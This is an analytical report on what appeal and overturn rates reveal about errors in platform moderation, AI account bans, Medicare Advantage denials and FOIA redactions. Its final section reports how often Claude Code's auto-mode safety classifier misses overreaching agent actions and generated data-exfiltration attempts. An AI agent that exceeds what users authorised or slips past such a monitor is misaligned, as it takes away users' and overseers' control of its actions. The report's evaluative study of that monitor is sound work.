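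Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act offers to an error rate that platforms calculate for themselves, but it has the same weakness as the overturn rates of System A and System B. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions users complained about and YouTube 9.6%, but this doesn't show that YouTube makes fewer mistakes. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million of the platforms' 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints". It may receive many frivolous complaints, or it may be too quick to call complaints frivolous. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes.

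TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in half a year, or about 84,000 a day. The law requires a person to take part, but the totals don't show how long anyone spent reviewing a complaint, or whether software or a person made the decisions that TikTok reversed.

Few people take their dispute on to an outside body. These bodies received 14,989 disputes in the same six months and decided 7,770, 85.5% of them against the platform. Maynard suggests that the cases that get this far may be stronger, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions. He doesn't say whether the 85.5% includes cases that the platform lost because it never sent the post. At the dispute body with the fullest published record, most of the platforms' losses happened for that reason.

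### When the platform doesn't send the post

Appeals Centre Europe is a dispute body certified in Ireland. It started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, the independent review panel that Meta created, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). After a user submits a form, the Centre checks that the dispute is within its scope, which excludes impersonation, hacked accounts and copyright, among other things. It then asks the platform for the content. If the platform provides it, the Centre's staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions that refer to human rights. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision for the user.

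Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes and found about 12,400 of them eligible, mostly about Facebook (5,194) and Instagram (4,955), followed by TikTok (1,738) and YouTube (488). It made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
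| Upheld the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of the 2,907 cases where it saw the content, and it rightly leads with this 59% rate. Platforms lost 88% of cases (9,092 of 10,285) when default decisions are included, which the Centre made against them without seeing the content.

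A user who disputes the removal of a post wins by default if the platform can't find the post again. This would happen whether the post was a death threat or a harmless recipe, so a default decision shows that the material was missing but not whether the removal was right.

As with refusals that nobody appealed, the unreviewed cases mean the error rate can only be given as a range. If the Centre's reviewers were always right, platforms were wrong in between 17% and 88% of the 10,285 cases. The 88% assumes that platforms were wrong in every unreviewed case, so presenting it as a finding is misleading. Tech Policy Press presented the equivalent figure from the Centre's first report as a finding, saying that over three-quarters of 1,500 rulings had gone against the platform, either because the decision was incorrect or because the platform hadn't provided the content. That report covered November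 2024 to August 2025, which overlaps with the period of the second report, so adding the two together would count some cases twice.

A suspicious reader might think that platforms withhold the posts they can't defend. This would be a stronger inference if losing cost them more than winning, but the ruling isn't binding and the platform pays the fee either way. The pattern of defaults also points to a duller explanation:

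| Dispute about | Decided after review | Default decisions | Overturned, of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported content left up | over 2,100 | about 1,100 | 63% |
| Removed content | nearly 600 | about 1,200 | 52% |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | about 5,000 | 35% |

When a platform has left a post up, the Centre can often view it through the link the user supplied. It can't do this with a removed post, which only the platform still has. With a suspended account, the platform may dispute that there is any particular post to send. Defaults become more common the more the Centre depends on the platform's help.

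*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, which found against the platform in 84.4% of all concluded proceedings but in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to send the material, User Rights decided 66% on the basis that information was missing, nearly always for the user. Two of the five authors work for User Rights, and the other three work for a company that sells moderation software and advice. Eder and colleagues use the 84.4% figure to argue that automated moderation needs outside correction, but neither that figure nor any of the Appeals Centre's separates automated decisions from human ones.

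Companies including Google, Meta and TikTok have objected to the EU dispute system's uneven expertise, unclear fees and unpredictable rules on sharing information. Their objections appear in a paper from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry initiative, which MLex summarises in *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). Sullivan and colleagues, who write from the partnership's position, concentrate on the fees. In the laboratory experiment that inspired Article 21, complainants paid a fee that they got back only if they won, and platforms' decisions became more accurate. In the final law the fee is optional and nominal, and competition between the dispute bodies has driven it to zero. Appeals Centre Europe announced a five-euro charge but never collected it.

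Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the system now rewards quantity over quality. A body that earns money per case and depends on users choosing it might also lean towards users, which would raise the overturn rate, although nobody has shown that any body does this. Free filing should lower the rate, because it lets in weak cases that a fee would have kept out. Nobody has measured either effect, so the 59% can't be corrected for them.

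### Removed posts and posts left up

The Centre overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave content up. The gap comes from hate speech, so it doesn't show that platforms generally approve too much rather than remove too much. Hate speech makes up 1,433 of the 2,160 left-up posts that the Centre reviewed, and it overturned the platform in 70% of them. It overturned 344 of the other 727 decisions, or 47%, slightly below the rate for removals.

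Many of the hate speech disputes were submitted in bulk by three organisations: digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium. They account for more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, and the Centre sided with them in 68% of these. Without their cases, the rate for content left up would fall to a little under 60%. These organisations study hate speech and choose which posts to contest, partly to build a record of where moderation fails. Their success rate partly reflects how well they choose, so it can't serve as an estimate for all the posts that users report.

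Bulk cases can also repeat one mistake many times. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram, many of them comments comparing Black players to monkeys. By the time of its report, the Centre had reviewed 20 and overturned Meta's decision in every one. These failures were real and serious for the players, but 20 similar comments from one evening are closer to one observation about Instagram's moderation than to 20 independent ones.

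Whether platforms err by removing too much or too little depends on the rule. For restricted goods and services, the Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave a post up. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave a post up. Among contested cases, platforms seem to have been too strict about restricted goods and too lenient about hate speech, a difference that a single overturn rate for all moderation would hide.

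A reviewer can also find that content should be restored with restrictions. A Czech photographer contested Facebook's removal of a nude photo in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta put it back in March 2026. The Centre did not begin accepting disputes about warning screens and reduced visibility until that month, so its report has no results on masking.

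Any of these overturned decisions could have been reasonable when it was made. The Centre asks whether the platform's decision was consistent with its policies, and it may see an explanation from the user that the original reviewer or system never had. That is especially likely for Meta, since the European Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram gave users no way to explain their internal appeals. The Centre also doesn't say how many of the decisions were made by software. It says only that most of digiQ's disputes concerned Slovak hate speech that had either escaped automated filters or never been assessed. These are different failures, and the Centre doesn't report how many posts fall into each group.

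How a platform responds to a ruling against it is only weak evidence of who was right. At User Rights, the final outcome matched the body's view in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Meta may have disagreed with the rulings or not acted on them. Cases in which the platform reverses its decision after reading the user's explanation, before any ruling, are more informative because the platform itself has changed its position. These made up 35.8% of the cases that User Rights completed. However, the explanation may have been new to the platform, and conceding is also an easy way to close a case.

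### Suspended accounts

Outside review has failed most completely for account suspensions. Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, reports in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that suspensions make up two-thirds of the eligible disputes from individual users. Users sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests to review a suspension, and more than 5,000 were eligible. The Centre received the content it needed to review the decision in fewer than 150 of these. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

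The Centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed, its lowest rate for any kind of dispute. The reviewed cases were at most 3% of the eligible disputes, and which ones were reviewed depended on whether the platforms could or would find the content. Suspensions for a single obvious violation may be the easiest to document, in which case the unreviewed suspensions would be mistaken more often. The opposite is also possible. The Centre asks only for the last post that led to the suspension, so even if the platforms answered every request, it would not see any earlier violations that counted towards the ban.

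Platforms give several reasons for sending nothing. Sometimes they tell the Centre that they can't locate the content, although the user has supplied everything the platform had agreed was necessary to find it. Sometimes they send something else, such as the user's profile description. The dispute bodies' joint position paper, the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), describes two arguments that platforms use to refuse to take part at all:

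- **Behaviour.** The platform suspended the account for how the user behaved, such as by impersonating someone, and Article 21 covers only decisions about information that users post.
- **Expiry.** The suspension or restriction has already ended, or the post would have disappeared by now anyway, so there is nothing left to dispute.

When platforms do take part, they tend to send only the disputed item. They hesitate to share surrounding material, such as the other comments in a thread, because they aren't sure whether EU data protection law allows it.

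The argument about behaviour is partly right. The ODS Network accepts that some suspensions have nothing to do with content, such as those for spreading malware, phishing or logging in from a blocked device. It objects to platforms using "behaviour" to describe repeated violations, where each strike came from a particular post, and impersonation, which usually involves a name, a picture and posts. It also objects to form letters that cite no post, policy or evidence. An outsider can't tell from such a letter whether the suspension was sound and beyond the Centre's remit, or whether the platform was avoiding a review.

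Platforms have a weaker case for refusing disputes about restrictions that have ended, because a restriction can do all its harm before it ends. In one example from the ODS Network, a user posted about a candidate on 25 November, before an election on 1 December. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on 3 December. When the user disputed the removal, the platform refused to engage because the restriction was over.

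In its first report, the Centre complained that YouTube had sent it no content, so it could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. According to Black Belt News Network, a YouTube spokesperson replied that the Centre had not put in place the privacy safeguards YouTube needed before it could share user data. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has sent its first items, though it still maintains that comments fall outside the Act.

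The European Commission published its *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* in November 2026. Outside consultants prepared the study, which lists the exchange of case information as one of five problem areas. It takes no position on whether any platform has broken the law.

### How TikTok can be 97.6% accurate and lose 46% of complaints

Platforms' own accuracy figures are very different from these overturn rates. TikTok (2025) claimed "strong accuracy" in a post about the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. Its report for the second half gives an accuracy figure of 97.6% for automated moderation. The trade site Global Dating Insights describes this as the share of automated decisions "confirmed correct upon subsequent checks". Unlike the appeal figures, it covers only automated decisions.

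A platform can arrive at such a figure in at least three ways. It can count complaints and treat a decision as correct unless someone successfully contested it. It can have staff re-examine a sample of decisions, as in the random audits described earlier. Or it can describe its quality checks in words, without giving a number outsiders could test. "Subsequent checks" sounds like a sample, but it could also mean checks made after a complaint.

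The complaint method produces a high accuracy figure almost automatically. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reported 258.7 million actions that it took on its own initiative to enforce its rules. Users complained 15.4 million times, and TikTok reversed 46.2% of those decisions, or about 7.1 million, which is 2.8% of all the actions. If every decision it did not reverse was correct, TikTok was right 97.2% of the time. This accuracy figure and the 46.2% overturn rate can both be true because users contest only a small and unusual part of what a platform does.

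TikTok's 7.1 million reversals do not disprove its claim that 97.6% of its decisions were right. They equal 2.8% of those decisions, while the claim implies that at most 2.4% were wrong. But the reversals cannot be treated as a minimum count of errors, because they may include human decisions and complaints about posts that TikTok left up, and some will concern actions from before July.

The choice of denominator matters even more. TikTok removed 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025, so most of its 258.7 million actions in the second half were probably not removals. If users mainly contest removals, the 7.1 million reversals would equal about a quarter of a half-year's removals. This comparison mixes two periods and two definitions, so it isn't an estimate of TikTok's error rate. But the error rate for the actions users mind most could be much higher than the average across all actions.

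*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects three measures of automated moderation from the reports of the eight largest social platforms. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone. Precision is the share of removals and other restrictions that were right. TikTok's 97.6% is a precision figure. Recall, as before, is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught.

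The three measures can be checked against each other. If a platform calculated them all on the same set of posts, they determine what share of those posts broke the rules:

share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of posts that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
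| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% |

The first four columns are the platforms' own figures, and the last is calculated from them with the formula. It can't be true that 96% of posts on TikTok break the rules, so TikTok must have measured its system on posts it had already flagged or acted on, or used different sets of posts for different measures. If it used posts it had already found, the 93.8% recall doesn't account for violating posts it never found. Global Dating Insights describes the 93.8% as the share of violating content that TikTok's systems handled without human review, which would fit this reading.

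YouTube's figures are consistent with a set of posts in which about 1% broke the rules. In a million posts from such a set, about 10,800 would be violations, and the system would catch 16 of them and wrongly act on two or three other posts. It would still be right about 98.9% of the million, because most posts are harmless and it would leave nearly all of those alone. YouTube may well have defined recall unusually, since it reports 99.96% recall for its ads. Either way, readers can learn almost nothing from the 98.9% about how YouTube treats posts that break the rules.

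Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of posts, because together they imply that 145% of the posts were violations. Rounding is too small to explain the discrepancy, but averaging separate results from different countries might explain it.

### Checking the reports against the EU database

A public EU database is another source that could settle some of this. Article 17 of the Act requires a platform to give the user a statement of reasons whenever it restricts content or an account, and large platforms send a version to the database. Each entry records whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million entries from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports for the same months.

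The database and the platforms' own reports should agree on how many actions each platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms. They roughly agree for Facebook, with 184 million actions in the database and 172 million in its report. They differ widely for TikTok (169 million in the database and 259 million in its report), YouTube (about 170,000 and 30 million, excluding ads) and X (none and 21 million). Using the database count for TikTok instead of the reported count would raise the share of its actions that were reversed from 2.8% to 4.2%.

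Platforms' records of automation are also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automated moderation but have marked no database entries as fully automated. X marks nearly all its entries as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because it typically acted on the day the content appeared. Pinterest describes 99% of its database decisions as partly automated but claims very high levels of full automation in its report. Earlier studies found the same kind of conflict at X, Facebook and Instagram, so the common template hasn't resolved it.

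Some of this may come from different interpretations of the same terms. A platform could call a removal automated because software carried it out, or human because a moderator had once judged an identical image. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X produce the two records, since its database entries were the worst of the eight platforms and its report was among the best. They assess only the quality of the reporting, not the moderation itself.

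The database's entries also contain no personal data and can't be linked to a particular post or user. Even if every platform labelled its decisions correctly, an outsider couldn't use the database to find out which of the 1,714 decisions that Appeals Centre Europe overturned were made by software.

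## Appeals against denied accounts, denied coverage and redacted records

AI developers ban users much as social networks suspend them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans in the first half of 2026. Users therefore appealed about 3.5% of bans, and about 10.6% of appeals succeeded.

### Banned accounts at Anthropic and OpenAI

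Anthropic's earlier figures look quite different. Those for late 2024 come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and Anthropic published those for late 2025 in a later edition of the same page:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
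| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Less accurate detection could explain this, as could a change in the reasons for bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) described bans as a response to breaches of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 edition adds breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. Someone banned under the region rules can send proof of where they live, which the system may never have had. Anthropic doesn't break its figures down by reason, so outsiders can't tell whether such cases drove the increase. The new wording may also just describe existing practice.

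The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.37% of all bans. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, and every appeal concerned a ban from the same six months, then between 0.4% and 97% of the bans were wrong. The true figure may well be near the bottom of that range, because spammers who open accounts by the thousand have little reason to appeal, but the counts can't show this. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 398,000 appeals it had decided by the end of June. If many were still pending, the overturn rate among decided appeals was higher than 10.6%.

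The appeal form affects who appeals. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users can open it only while logged in to the banned account, so anyone who has lost the password has to appeal another way.

OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but none for bans or appeals. The company reports complaints from EU users in separate data files. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that these files record warnings under the heading for suspensions, and that one piece of content can produce several recorded actions. Dividing complaints by "suspensions" would therefore understate how often suspended people complain. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* says that users can appeal warnings too. This also makes the overturn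 rate hard to interpret, because a warning affects the user much less than a ban.

A company can also correct bans without an appeal. In June 2026, OpenAI announced on its status page that a fault had "incorrectly suspended" some accounts, and the company restored them in bulk. If it leaves these restorations out of its appeal figures, the figures will omit errors it has publicly admitted, but including them will distort the count, as bulk restorations of posts do.

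The same fault raised doubts about appeals that OpenAI had already rejected. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) claimed on OpenAI's forum that people who appealed at once stayed banned, while those who waited got their accounts back. OpenAI's staff replied that his ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had reviewed it by hand. Another user, rvarella, was banned on 5 June and said in *Account Deactivated* that his appeal was rejected automatically. Staff confirmed the fault but upheld his ban without giving further reasons. The exchanges don't establish whether either ban was wrong. An appeal does little to expose a fault if the reviewer relies on the same faulty record, and users who don't know what they are accused of can't point out what the record is missing.

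Users have also complained about how quickly OpenAI rejects appeals. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a user who claimed that OpenAI rejected one appeal within minutes and another in about a minute. OpenAI wrote in its EU report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against terminated accounts. A minute leaves little time for a careful review, but the timing comes from the user, and OpenAI hadn't said how many people were affected.

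### When a chat model refuses a single request

All these appeals concern accounts or shared content. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the enforcement actions it may take, including account restrictions, warnings, and limits on sharing. A chat model's refusal to answer a question isn't on the list, and a user whose question is refused usually gets no case number or second reviewer.

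EU law doesn't fill this gap. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, with extra duties from January 2027. But the Digital Services Act's complaint procedure applies to online platforms, not search engines. It also covers only restrictions on users' posts or accounts, so it doesn't cover a refusal to write something new.

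Users can respond to a refusal in other ways that leave some evidence. The simplest is the thumbs-down button under an answer. If the company stores the click with the conversation and the model version, a reviewer can later see the exact input the model received, which is more than many appeal files contain. But a click shows only that someone was unhappy, and a fraudster whom the model rightly refused can click as easily as a nurse with a legitimate question about overdoses. Nobody has decided the case a second time, so there are no reversals to count.

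People also rephrase refused requests. Suppose the gas supplier's assistant refuses an analyst who asks for "customer records from Leeds", then complies when she asks for "Leeds records with names removed". The second request added relevant information, so the first refusal may have been reasonable, although a question would have been better. A new wording can also succeed because it hides a harmful purpose, or by luck. If a model refuses a particular question 70% of the time, someone who sends it unchanged three more times has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one answer. A company can check for luck by sending both wordings many times to the same version of the model. If the model answers them about equally often, the rephrasing made no difference.

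Verified-access programmes work more like a formal appeal, but they judge the person instead of the request. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber verifies security professionals' identities and then relaxes some of the refusals that ordinary users meet. Developers have made similar arrangements for some biology researchers. An application can show that a refused user had a legitimate purpose, but it does so with facts the model didn't have, like the passport in the gas supplier's appeals.

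These programmes are better evidence about the policy than about any single refusal. A developer that links applications to earlier refusals can count how many verified researchers it had turned away, and for which kinds of request. That count is the minimum number of legitimate users the policy affected. The developer still can't work out what proportion of refused users were legitimate, because researchers with an employer to vouch for them are more likely to apply than students or hobbyists, and attackers have good reason not to apply.

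Users can contest an approval by reporting an answer they object to. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested this in September 2025 by posing as a 13-year-old girl and reporting harmful answers from ChatGPT. It published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The company may have read the reports it didn't answer, but a user whose report goes unanswered gets no second decision.

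### Few appeals and many reversals in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance has much better records of denials and appeals. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. These insurers require prior authorisation for some care, meaning they must approve it before they will pay.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, draws on figures that insurers submit to the government. KFF found that insurers denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed.

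That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. The reversals equal about 9% of all denials. If the appeal decisions were all correct, between 9% and 98% of the patients denied care should have received at least some of what they asked for.

People often read the 80.7% as an error rate anyway. In a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, patients' families alleged that nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, had a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Even if the reversal figure is right, it covers only appealed denials.

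A random sample of denials gives a better idea of those that patients did not appeal. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general published a review of denials that fifteen of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had made during one week of June 2019. It found that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. By KFF's figures, patients appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and won more than eight in ten appeals, so reversals came to at least 6% of all denials. The high success rate on appeal is therefore compatible with the 13%, and appeals may have corrected about half of the wrongful denials. The comparison is rough because the sample covers one week and some reversals depended on new evidence.

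These reversals don't prove that the denials were unreasonable, again mainly because an appeal may include new evidence. A doctor who requests a back scan may forget to attach the notes showing that the patient has already tried physiotherapy, and send them only with the appeal. KFF points out that a high overturn rate could reflect such missing documents or requests that the insurer should have approved from the start.

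Missing paperwork doesn't always excuse the insurer, which may already have had the notes from an earlier claim or could have asked for them before denying the scan. The inspector general found that some denials for lack of documentation were made when the existing medical records were sufficient. To tell these cases apart, the appeal reviewer would have to record which document changed the result and whether the insurer already had it. KFF notes that insurers don't have to report the reasons for their appeal decisions, or even which services the appeals concerned.

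KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier 7.7% denial rate and 80.7% reversal rate, because the 2025 figures come from the websites of six large insurers, leave out appeals of urgent requests, and use averages weighted by the number of members. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate a 2025 appeal rate from these reports.

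The overturn rate also depends on what happens to an appeal that fails. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial. Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic step, and their insurers reversed 47% and 43% of appealed denials, respectively. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers review their own denials more carefully. If so, that care explains part of Medicare Advantage's higher overturn rate, and its insurers may be no worse at making first decisions.

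In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, appeal and success rates vary widely by service. In 2022, people appealed 19.6% of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of those appeals. As with System A and System B, the difference in success rates may come from who appealed rather than how often the first decisions were wrong.

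None of these figures shows how many denials software made. KFF thinks the typical response time of about a day partly reflects the use of AI and electronic systems, but a fast answer could also come from a simple rule or from a person with a short form. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Since January 2026, the government has been testing AI-assisted prior authorisation for selected services in six states.

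About a quarter of the 2024 denials were partial, such as when an insurer approved 10 of 14 therapy sessions. The patient then knows that four sessions were denied, but a person who receives a redacted record may not know what was withheld.

### Contesting a passage that nobody will show

Redaction hides the text a reader would need to argue that it should be visible. American courts have dealt with this problem since the 1970s under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and lists the exemptions under which an agency may withhold them. The agency must mark how much it has deleted and under which exemption, unless doing so would reveal something protected. The requester can appeal within the agency and then go to court, where the judge considers the question afresh and the agency must justify what it withheld.

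In the leading case, *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a law professor named Robert Vaughn sought government reports on how agencies managed their staff. The agency withheld them, relying on an official's general statement that exemptions applied. The appeals court recognised that Vaughn couldn't contest this statement without having read the reports, and that a judge would struggle to check a large number of documents without an opponent to point out weaknesses in the agency's claims. It required the agency to provide an itemised list matching each withheld part to an exemption and a specific reason.

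Lawyers now call such a list a Vaughn index. An entry might read "page 3, lines 4–6: home addresses of two junior employees; personal privacy; neither had a role in the decision". The requester still can't see the addresses, but he can reply that the employees did make the decision, that the agency has already published the addresses, or that it could have released the street names. If the entry were only "personal information", he would have nothing specific to dispute.

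A judge can also read the unredacted document in private, which lawyers call in camera inspection. Congress wrote this power into the Act in 1974. Judges don't have to use it, and they often rely on the index if it is detailed enough. Private inspection shows the judge what was redacted, but the requester can't comment on what the judge finds, so the judge might overlook a name that was the whole reason for the request.

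Courts may let an agency index only a sample of the documents it withholds when there are too many to list. In *Bonner v. Department of State* (1991), the government released some of the sampled documents it had initially withheld. The appeals court held that the government still had to justify originally withholding them, because otherwise the sample couldn't show how many of the other documents it had wrongly withheld. The court also recognised that documents can become safe to release with time, so a later release doesn't by itself prove an earlier mistake. The same test would be useful for account bans and insurance denials, where published reversal counts don't show which decisions were justified when the company made them.

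A company that redacts with software could copy most of this procedure. Suppose the gas supplier's masking tool hides 600 postcodes from an analyst who was entitled to them. She can't see the hidden values, but a reviewer who has the original table can compare it with the masked copy and find every hidden cell. If the tool recorded "full address" as its reason for each one, the reviewer can see that it mistook postcodes for full addresses. A record that gives only "personal data, 94% confident" doesn't identify the rule, so the reviewer would have to guess what went wrong.

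The reason has to date from the original decision. An agency usually prepares a Vaughn index once it is in court, so the index shows whether the agency can defend the redaction now, which may not be why the redaction was made. If software blacked out a paragraph because of a false match and a lawyer later finds an exemption that covers it, the redaction may be right even though the process was unreasonable.

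Appeals rarely reveal names that the software should have hidden, and a judge who inspects only the withheld passages won't find them either. Testing the software on documents with the correct redactions already marked can catch both missed names and wrongly hidden passages. Federal agencies' annual reports don't provide this information. They count decided appeals as affirmed, partly reversed or completely reversed, but don't separate redactions that software proposed from those that people made, or show how much text a partial reversal released.

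### Rights to a human reviewer and an explanation

European law gives people some rights to contest automated decisions even where a company offers no appeal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law permits them. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

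Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if an employee really considers each case. Approving the system's decisions without reviewing them isn't enough. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts had been little more than symbolic. The drivers had also lost income, so the effect on them was plainly significant. Someone banned from a chatbot would have a harder time showing a significant effect unless she depended on it for work, and a person refused one answer would usually have no case.

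Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, although Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that Article 15 entitled her to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data to reach the result. Showing how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula wouldn't. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see, much as a judge does after inspecting records privately.

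Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took a real part. But it gives no right to a second review, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

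The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. It doesn't include banning someone from a chatbot or answering requests for gas customers' records, so neither would normally entitle anyone to an explanation under Article 86. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for the listed high-risk systems to December 2027, so anyone who invokes the right before then may first have to argue that it already applies.

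## Tests on cases whose correct answer is already marked

Appeals reveal few wrongful approvals and few names that masking software failed to hide, because the people who could complain either gain from the mistake or never learn of it. An organisation that wants to know how often these mistakes happen has to look for them, usually by testing the system on cases whose correct answers someone has already worked out.

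The supplier could take 1,000 old requests, have staff label each one with the decision the rule required, and then run the assistant on them without the labels. Every test case has a label, whether or not anyone would have appealed the decision. The miss rate is the share of requests the assistant should have refused but approved. The wrongful refusal rate is the share it should have approved but refused. The supplier needs both figures because an assistant that refuses everything has a miss rate of zero.

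Staff also have to choose whether to label each case by who the requester turned out to be or by what the file showed at the time. Approving a thief who passed every check counts as an error under the first method, which measures wrong decisions, but as correct under the second, which comes closer to measuring unreasonable decisions.

### The approval classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It used to ask the user before most steps that could do damage. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, instead sorts these steps into safe and unsafe and approves or blocks them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise.

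Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version, in which the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a bad action. A quick first check flags anything doubtful. In a slower second check, the classifier reasons before deciding whether to block the flagged action.

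Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of cases:

| Cases | Error measured | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data to outsiders | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

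An agent overreaches when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 52 examples came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Overreaches that nobody noticed couldn't get into the set, so it also has a selection problem. If the overreaches that people notice are also easier for the classifier to spot, the 17% miss rate is too low an estimate.

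Anthropic created the 1,000 generated cases to be dangerous, so they needed no separate labelling. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 real actions were harmless. If it assumed they were, some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct, in which case the true rate of wrongful blocks would be below 0.4%.

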